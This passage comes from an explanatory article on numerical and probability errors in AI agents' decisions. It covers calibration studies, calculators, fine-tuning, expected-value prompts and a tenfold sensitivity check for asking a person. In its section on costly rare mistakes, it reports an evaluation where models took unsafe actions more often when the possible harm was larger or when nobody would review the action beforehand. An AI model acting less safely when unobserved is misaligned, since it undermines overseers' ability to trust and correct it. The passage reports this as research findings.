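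A model that is cautious about a 1% chance of $10 million won't necessarily tell people to stay in their jobs. Lottery tests can still be useful for agents, though. An agent that compares insurance policies or bids for contracts faces stated prices and estimated probabilities, which is much closer to a lottery than to a career dilemma. The study's advice scores also can't reveal numerical errors, because they measure how risky a reply is, not whether it is right.

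### The right option with the wrong probability

Some companies hand an agent's individual choices to a faster, more specialized system. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, TypeSafe AI's Jev, in *General Decision Models*. Jev reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text.

In one test, Jev was told only how common each of four labels was and had to estimate the probability that a hidden item had each one. It picked the most likely label in all 100 cases, but gave that label an average probability of about 89%, when the true average was about 36%. When a clue changed the probabilities, Jev picked the most likely label in only 67 of 100 cases.

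Language models that could reason first were far more accurate. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B picked the most likely label every time in both tests, and its probabilities for that label were off by less than one percentage point on average. Even with reasoning off, its average error was about three points when there was no clue, compared with 54 for Jev.

Jev's errors are surprising because its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well on Duan and colleagues' main benchmark, and better than any ordinary language model they tested. Most of those questions have one correct answer that a capable model can work out, so high confidence is often justified. When the outcome depends on chance, 89% confidence in something that happens 36% of the time is wrong however capable the model is.

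As in the earlier game with red and blue boxes, an overstated probability does no harm if the agent only needs the likeliest option. It matters when the agent can pay to avoid a mistake. Suppose one of four parts in a server has failed, and the agent can replace only one before the office opens. Replacing the wrong part leads to a $10,000 outage, and a technician can identify the faulty part for $2,000. With Jev's average figures, the calculation is:

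| | Chance that the likeliest part is the wrong one | Expected loss without the technician | Calls the technician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 64.4% | $6,440 | Yes |
| Jev's probabilities | 10.65% | $1,065 | No |

Jev understates the probability of a mistake by a factor of about six, an exponent error of −0.8. The agent would choose wrongly whenever the technician's fee was between $1,065 and $6,440. With a fee of $500 or $8,000, it would still choose correctly. Duan and colleagues didn't test options with very small probabilities.

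They also let Jev choose the actions of a customer service agent, while a language model wrote the messages and filled in the details. The agent completed 66.1% of its tasks, compared with 77.6% when the language model made all the choices. The typical task took less time, but the slowest ones took longer because the agent had to recover from its mistakes.

Small errors can add up to a drop of this size. The tasks took about 13.4 turns on average. If each turn carried an independent extra chance of ruining the task, a chance of only 1.2% would be enough:

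77.6% × 0.988^13.4 ≈ 66%.

Some failures began when Jev picked the wrong tool, and others when the language model filled in the wrong details. These failures show that an error in one step can spoil a long task, but Duan and colleagues don't trace any of them to a misjudged probability.

### When rare mistakes are very costly

Two recent tests cover agents that could do serious harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stops an agent at a point where its next action could be unsafe, changes one feature of the situation, and has the model continue. Unsafe actions were especially common when the test changed the scale of the possible harm or the degree of oversight. When nobody would review the action beforehand, the model acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases where it had previously acted safely.

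Of these findings, the result for scale most closely resembles scope insensitivity in an agent's actions. An agent that acts unsafely when more people could be hurt may have overlooked the larger number, given it too little weight, or prioritized finishing the task. *AURA-Eval* separately records whether the model's reasoning recognizes the risk, which could help distinguish these explanations, but it doesn't record whether the reasoning recognizes how large the harm could be.

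*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) scored the risk of every step agents took and found that, without special safeguards, a small share of steps had very high scores. The pattern was similar for all four underlying models. An average score could easily hide such steps. But the scores came from an automated scorer, and the experiment didn't involve misread amounts or probabilities.

There is little direct evidence that misreading powers of ten changes what agents do. In medicine, a model that confused micrograms with milligrams could recommend a thousand times the right dose. This is plausible because Mistral Small 4 made thousandfold errors when converting lengths and other quantities, but we can't infer from errors on school problems how often a medical system would make them or whether a pharmacist would notice.

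In finance and operations, even very rare errors could have a large effect when an agent adds up numbers or picks the largest. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 contracts worth $35,000 each and misreads one as $35 million. It reads 99.9% of the contracts correctly, but its estimate of their total value is about $70 million instead of $35 million. If its job is to find the largest contract for a manager to cancel, it will pick the one it misread.

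## What reduces these errors?

A calculator works well for reducing multiplication errors, but an agent that misreads a $35,000 contract as $35 million will still get the wrong total. Each step of a decision needs its own remedy, because a remedy for one step often doesn't correct errors from an earlier step.

### Calculators and code

*SciDA* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific problems with and without a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes. The interpreter raised its average score from 30.20 to 40.19. Code prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still has to pick the formula and supply the numbers.

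*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes a library of 22 hand-written medical calculators, the standard formulas doctors use to estimate things like a patient's risk. The library covered 440 of 1,100 test cases and scored 40.0% on the full set, so it got every case it covered right and answered none of the others. A model that writes its own code can attempt the remaining cases, but it can also misunderstand them. The paper cites earlier findings that most errors in choosing a calculator come from misreading the case, not from arithmetic.

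A tool that validates its inputs can catch some wrong ones. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a model turns each medical rule into a Python function before it sees the test cases. The function converts units and validates its inputs, and the system tests each draft on eight training examples. A similar function for the software company could reject any loss below $10 million if past outages had all cost much more. It would catch a $2 billion loss misread as $2 million, but not one misread as $200 million, and that error is still large enough to make the agent skip the check.

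Consistent notation makes it easier to pass numbers to a tool. An agent's calculator could mishandle scientific notation, as Atta-Duncan's grading program did. A fixed rule for rewriting the answers solved that problem, and a similar rule would help with the calculator's inputs. But rewriting a number won't correct it if the model has already misread it, for example by dropping three zeros.

### Training models to handle numbers

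Yang and colleagues left tools out of their experiments because calling one for every number takes time and they think a model should be able to handle basic numbers alone. They first trained small models from scratch on numbers written in unusual ways. Adding leading zeros, so that 42 becomes 0042, made the models better at adding numbers longer than those in training. Writing the digits backwards helped about as much, and combining the two changes was no better than either alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that both changes mainly help a model line up digits with the same place value.

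An existing model improved without any change of format. After 800 steps of fine-tuning on a mix of all the benchmark's tasks, Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them, including adding decimals and picking the larger of two numbers. It improved little on some tasks that involve individual digits. New formats or tokenizers made the fine-tuned model worse, probably because they clashed with what it had already learned. (Zheng and colleagues did improve a Llama model by regrouping its digits, but they used tokens it already knew.)

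Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to follow a written procedure line by line. The table compares this version with two models that answered immediately.

| Task | Llama following a procedure | Fine-tuned Llama, immediate answer | GPT-4o, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding six-digit decimals | 100% | 79% | 66% |
| Multiplying fractions with three-digit numbers | 88% | 20% | 20% |
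| Finding the remainder with six-digit integers | 67% | 8% | 1% |

Following the procedure took about 17 times as long as answering immediately, and adding seven-digit decimals required more than the 2,000 tokens allowed. Current reasoning models can use many more tokens, but a calculator does the same work faster. Neither this training nor the extra probe loss described earlier helps a model find the right number in a contract.

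### Reasoning before choosing

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on the same three pairs of gambles, each with a version for gains and one for losses. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes.

The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always follows expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which aren't trained to reason at length, and 0.14 for people. Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but often changed the conversational models' choices. With lists of past outcomes, all the leading models followed expected value less closely, though the reasoning models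 changed less.

The gap in correlation overstates the practical difference, because some of the options were almost equally good. In one pair, the expected value is $33 for a 33% chance of $100 and $32.64 for a 34% chance of $96, so choosing the worse gamble costs 36 cents on average.

The measure of sensitivity to framing has a different problem, because it counts consistent caution as inconsistency. A cautious chooser might prefer a certain $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000, and a certain loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000. The measure counts these choices as inconsistent because only the second has the higher expected value. Caution can't explain why a choice changes when the options swap places, so the result for order is better evidence that reasoning helps. None of the gambles involved more than $5,000 or a probability below 10%.

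Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often helped less than asking for a single sentence. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that answered in that order chose before it did any math. The result is therefore not evidence against reasoning before choosing.

A small experiment in kosti's blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* shows how badly a model can choose when it has no room to calculate. The model must choose between two bets on the roll of a 1,024-sided die, answering with a single letter. Bet A pays $50 if the number is prime, and bet B pays a varying amount if it isn't. Since 172 of the numbers are prime, A wins 16.8% of the time, and B becomes the better bet once it pays more than about $10.09.

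Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose B. Its choices implied that the chance of a prime was only about one in 10,000, an exponent error of −3.2. But when kosti asked the models for the probability directly, still without letting them reason, they all gave close estimates. Claude probably favored the more likely bet, or the letter B, without weighing the payouts.

In a follow-up, *Adding Facts and Watching LLMs Snap to Rationality*, kosti added the steps of the calculation to the prompt one at a time. Most models switched bets at the right payout once the prompt contained both expected values. The test had only three runs per model, but the result fits the earlier finding that models compare two amounts much more reliably than they multiply without writing out the steps. A company could therefore have a program calculate each option's expected value and put the results in the prompt before the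 agent chooses.

### Training a model to act on its own estimate

Writing out the expected values doesn't help if the stakes have already distorted the model's probability estimate. Yamin and colleagues tested for this distortion in six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and described each case in a short text. They asked each model five times how likely the event was, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they showed the model the same text along with the loss from each possible mistake, and asked it to state a probability and make a decision.

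The cost ratio took five values, from 10:1 to 1:10. Each problem also appeared in eight framings, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or accepting a flat fee. With two repetitions, that made 16,000 decision prompts.

Yamin and colleagues measured two errors separately:

- **Belief distortion** is the average of |p′ − p|, where p is the estimate before the model sees the costs and p′ is the estimate it gives with its choice.
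- **Decision error** is the share of choices that don't follow from p′.

In the student example from the first section, support is worth providing once the chance of a dropout reaches about 9%. Suppose a model first estimates 6%, raises this to 20% after being shown the costs, and then withholds support. Its estimate has shifted by 14 percentage points, and its choice is also wrong given the new estimate, because 20% is above the 9% threshold. Because a model's answers vary at random, the researchers estimated how much distortion would appear by chance and removed it from the results.

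Before training, models that answered directly contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of their choices, and the larger models were barely better. Seeing the costs also shifted their estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance would explain.

The training examples paired each model's original estimate with the choice that had the lower expected cost under that estimate. They didn't include whether the event happened. Some versions learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write out the calculation.

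Training on short answers reduced the distortion to between 2 and 12 points. Training on written calculations improved the choices more. After that training, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models made decision errors in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. But asking these three models to reason step by step had already lowered their error rates to between 5% and 8%, so training mattered most for the weakest models.

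On datasets covering subjects left out of training, the short-answer versions of five of the six models had decision error rates within three percentage points of their rates on familiar datasets. These versions did much worse on new kinds of framing, making decision errors 16% to 43% of the time when training left out a whole class, such as both betting and trading. Even with written calculations, three models did worse on such framings than they had before training, when asked to reason. This suggests that the models partly learned particular formats instead of the general rule.

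In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how long an intervention takes. A model should name the missing cost and decline to choose. Untrained models that answered directly were right about what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%, and to 99.7% for the largest Gemma model. But models that had to both check for missing costs and decide made more decision errors. The researchers therefore had one trained model check the information and another make the decision. This combination was right 88% to 99% of the time for five of the six models.

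The study is good evidence that training can connect estimates to choices, but it doesn't cover extreme numbers. Its lowest threshold for acting was about 9%, while the threshold for the $500 software check is one in four million. Its measure of distortion would also miss the errors that matter most at such small probabilities. If an agent lowered its estimate from one in a million to one in ten million, it would skip the check, but the measured distortion would be only 0.00009 percentage points. Measuring the exponent error would reveal the shift.

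Coherence also doesn't make an estimate accurate. A model that puts the chance of a fault at one in a billion will learn to skip the check every time, even if that estimate is far too low.

A company can use part of this method without training anything. It can use a separate request, which doesn't mention the $2 billion, to ask the agent how likely a fault is. The stakes then can't distort the estimate, and a program can do the multiplication.

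### Prompts that ask for expected value or utility

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested a one-sentence instruction for models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Across 12 models, it increased rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. These models all predate reasoning modes, so the effect on current models may differ.

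Longer instructions didn't help. On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't improve answers further. Adding a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced rational answers by about 29%. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary may also have made the human mistakes more prominent, despite the warning.

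Huang and colleagues asked their 28 models to calculate the expected value of the St. Petersburg game before bidding. Twenty-three still made finite bids, compared with 25 or 26 without the calculation. The median bid was again $10 or $20, depending on the temperature. Most models therefore didn't base their bids on the infinite expected value even after working it out.

The calculation had a larger effect when the prompt mentioned a budget. When a player had $10,000 and could play 100 times, 22 models were classed as bidding the full $100 per game, up from 13 at one temperature and 15 at the other. As shown earlier, a player who follows that advice has less than a 2% chance of getting the $10,000 back.

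### When expected value is the wrong target

Pushing a model to maximize expected value can make its advice worse. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet a company's money, with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Betting everything each round multiplies expected wealth by 1.2. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times the starting amount, but the chance that the company has any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

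Maximizing expected utility can avoid this. With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, and the best stake is 20% of the company's wealth each time (2 × 0.6 − 1). A company that wants its agent to avoid ruin should tell it how much money the company has and how cautious to be, rather than to maximize expected value.

Other limits don't fit easily into either calculation. A company may have promised a client not to delete any records, and it won't want its agent to break that promise whenever the expected savings are large enough. It can state such limits separately and have the agent rule out options that violate them before comparing the rest. Limits on accidents need a stated probability, such as "no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of an outage", because an agent that took a ban on accidents literally could hardly do anything.

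Unreliable figures are a harder problem, because an agent that acts consistently on its figures will do so even when they are wrong. If it misreads the $2 billion loss as $2 trillion, it will pay up to $2 million for the check. A less consistent agent might refuse that price by chance.

### Testing the choice against a tenfold error

An agent can keep the calculation but test whether a plausible error would change the choice. It should start by giving a range. "Between $13 and $310,000" is more useful to a manager than "$2,000" if the agent is that uncertain. Models' ranges tend to be too narrow, though the correction described for Fermi questions can widen them.

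The agent can then divide and multiply the expected loss by ten. If the choice stays the same, it can go ahead. If the choice flips, it should ask a person. For a single expected loss and a single cost, the choice survives when

|log₁₀(expected loss / cost of the check)| > 1.

The table applies this test to an estimated expected loss of $2,000.

| Cost of the check | If the loss is $200 | If the loss is $2,000 | If the loss is $20,000 | What the agent does |
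|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Run | Run | Run | Runs the check |
| $500 | Skip | Run | Run | Asks a person |
| $5,000 | Skip | Skip | Run | Asks a person |
| $50,000 | Skip | Skip | Skip | Skips the check |

The tenfold test doesn't catch a confusion between "million" and "billion". An agent that makes this mistake will calculate an expected loss of $2 and test values from $0.20 to $20. These are all far below the $500 cost of the check, so the agent will skip it without asking anyone. A thousandfold test would catch the mistake, but it would also send a person every decision about a $500 check where the expected loss is between 50 cents and $500,000. Having the agent return to the document to confirm the unit, the scale word and the number of zeros takes less work. The agent can then use the tenfold test for figures it had to estimate.

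Even for estimates, a factor of ten may be too small. In the earlier example with uncertainty about both the probability and the loss, there is about a 37% chance that the true expected loss is more than ten times higher or lower than the estimate. A company could use a larger factor for unfamiliar risks, but this would cause more interruptions. There seems to be no published test of how many bad decisions such a rule would prevent in real work.

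Asking a person also costs money. If an engineer's review costs more than $500, the agent should run the check without asking. If the review is worthwhile, the engineer needs to see both the agent's calculation and the line of the contract that states the loss. Someone who sees only "expected loss: $2" will probably agree to skip the check.
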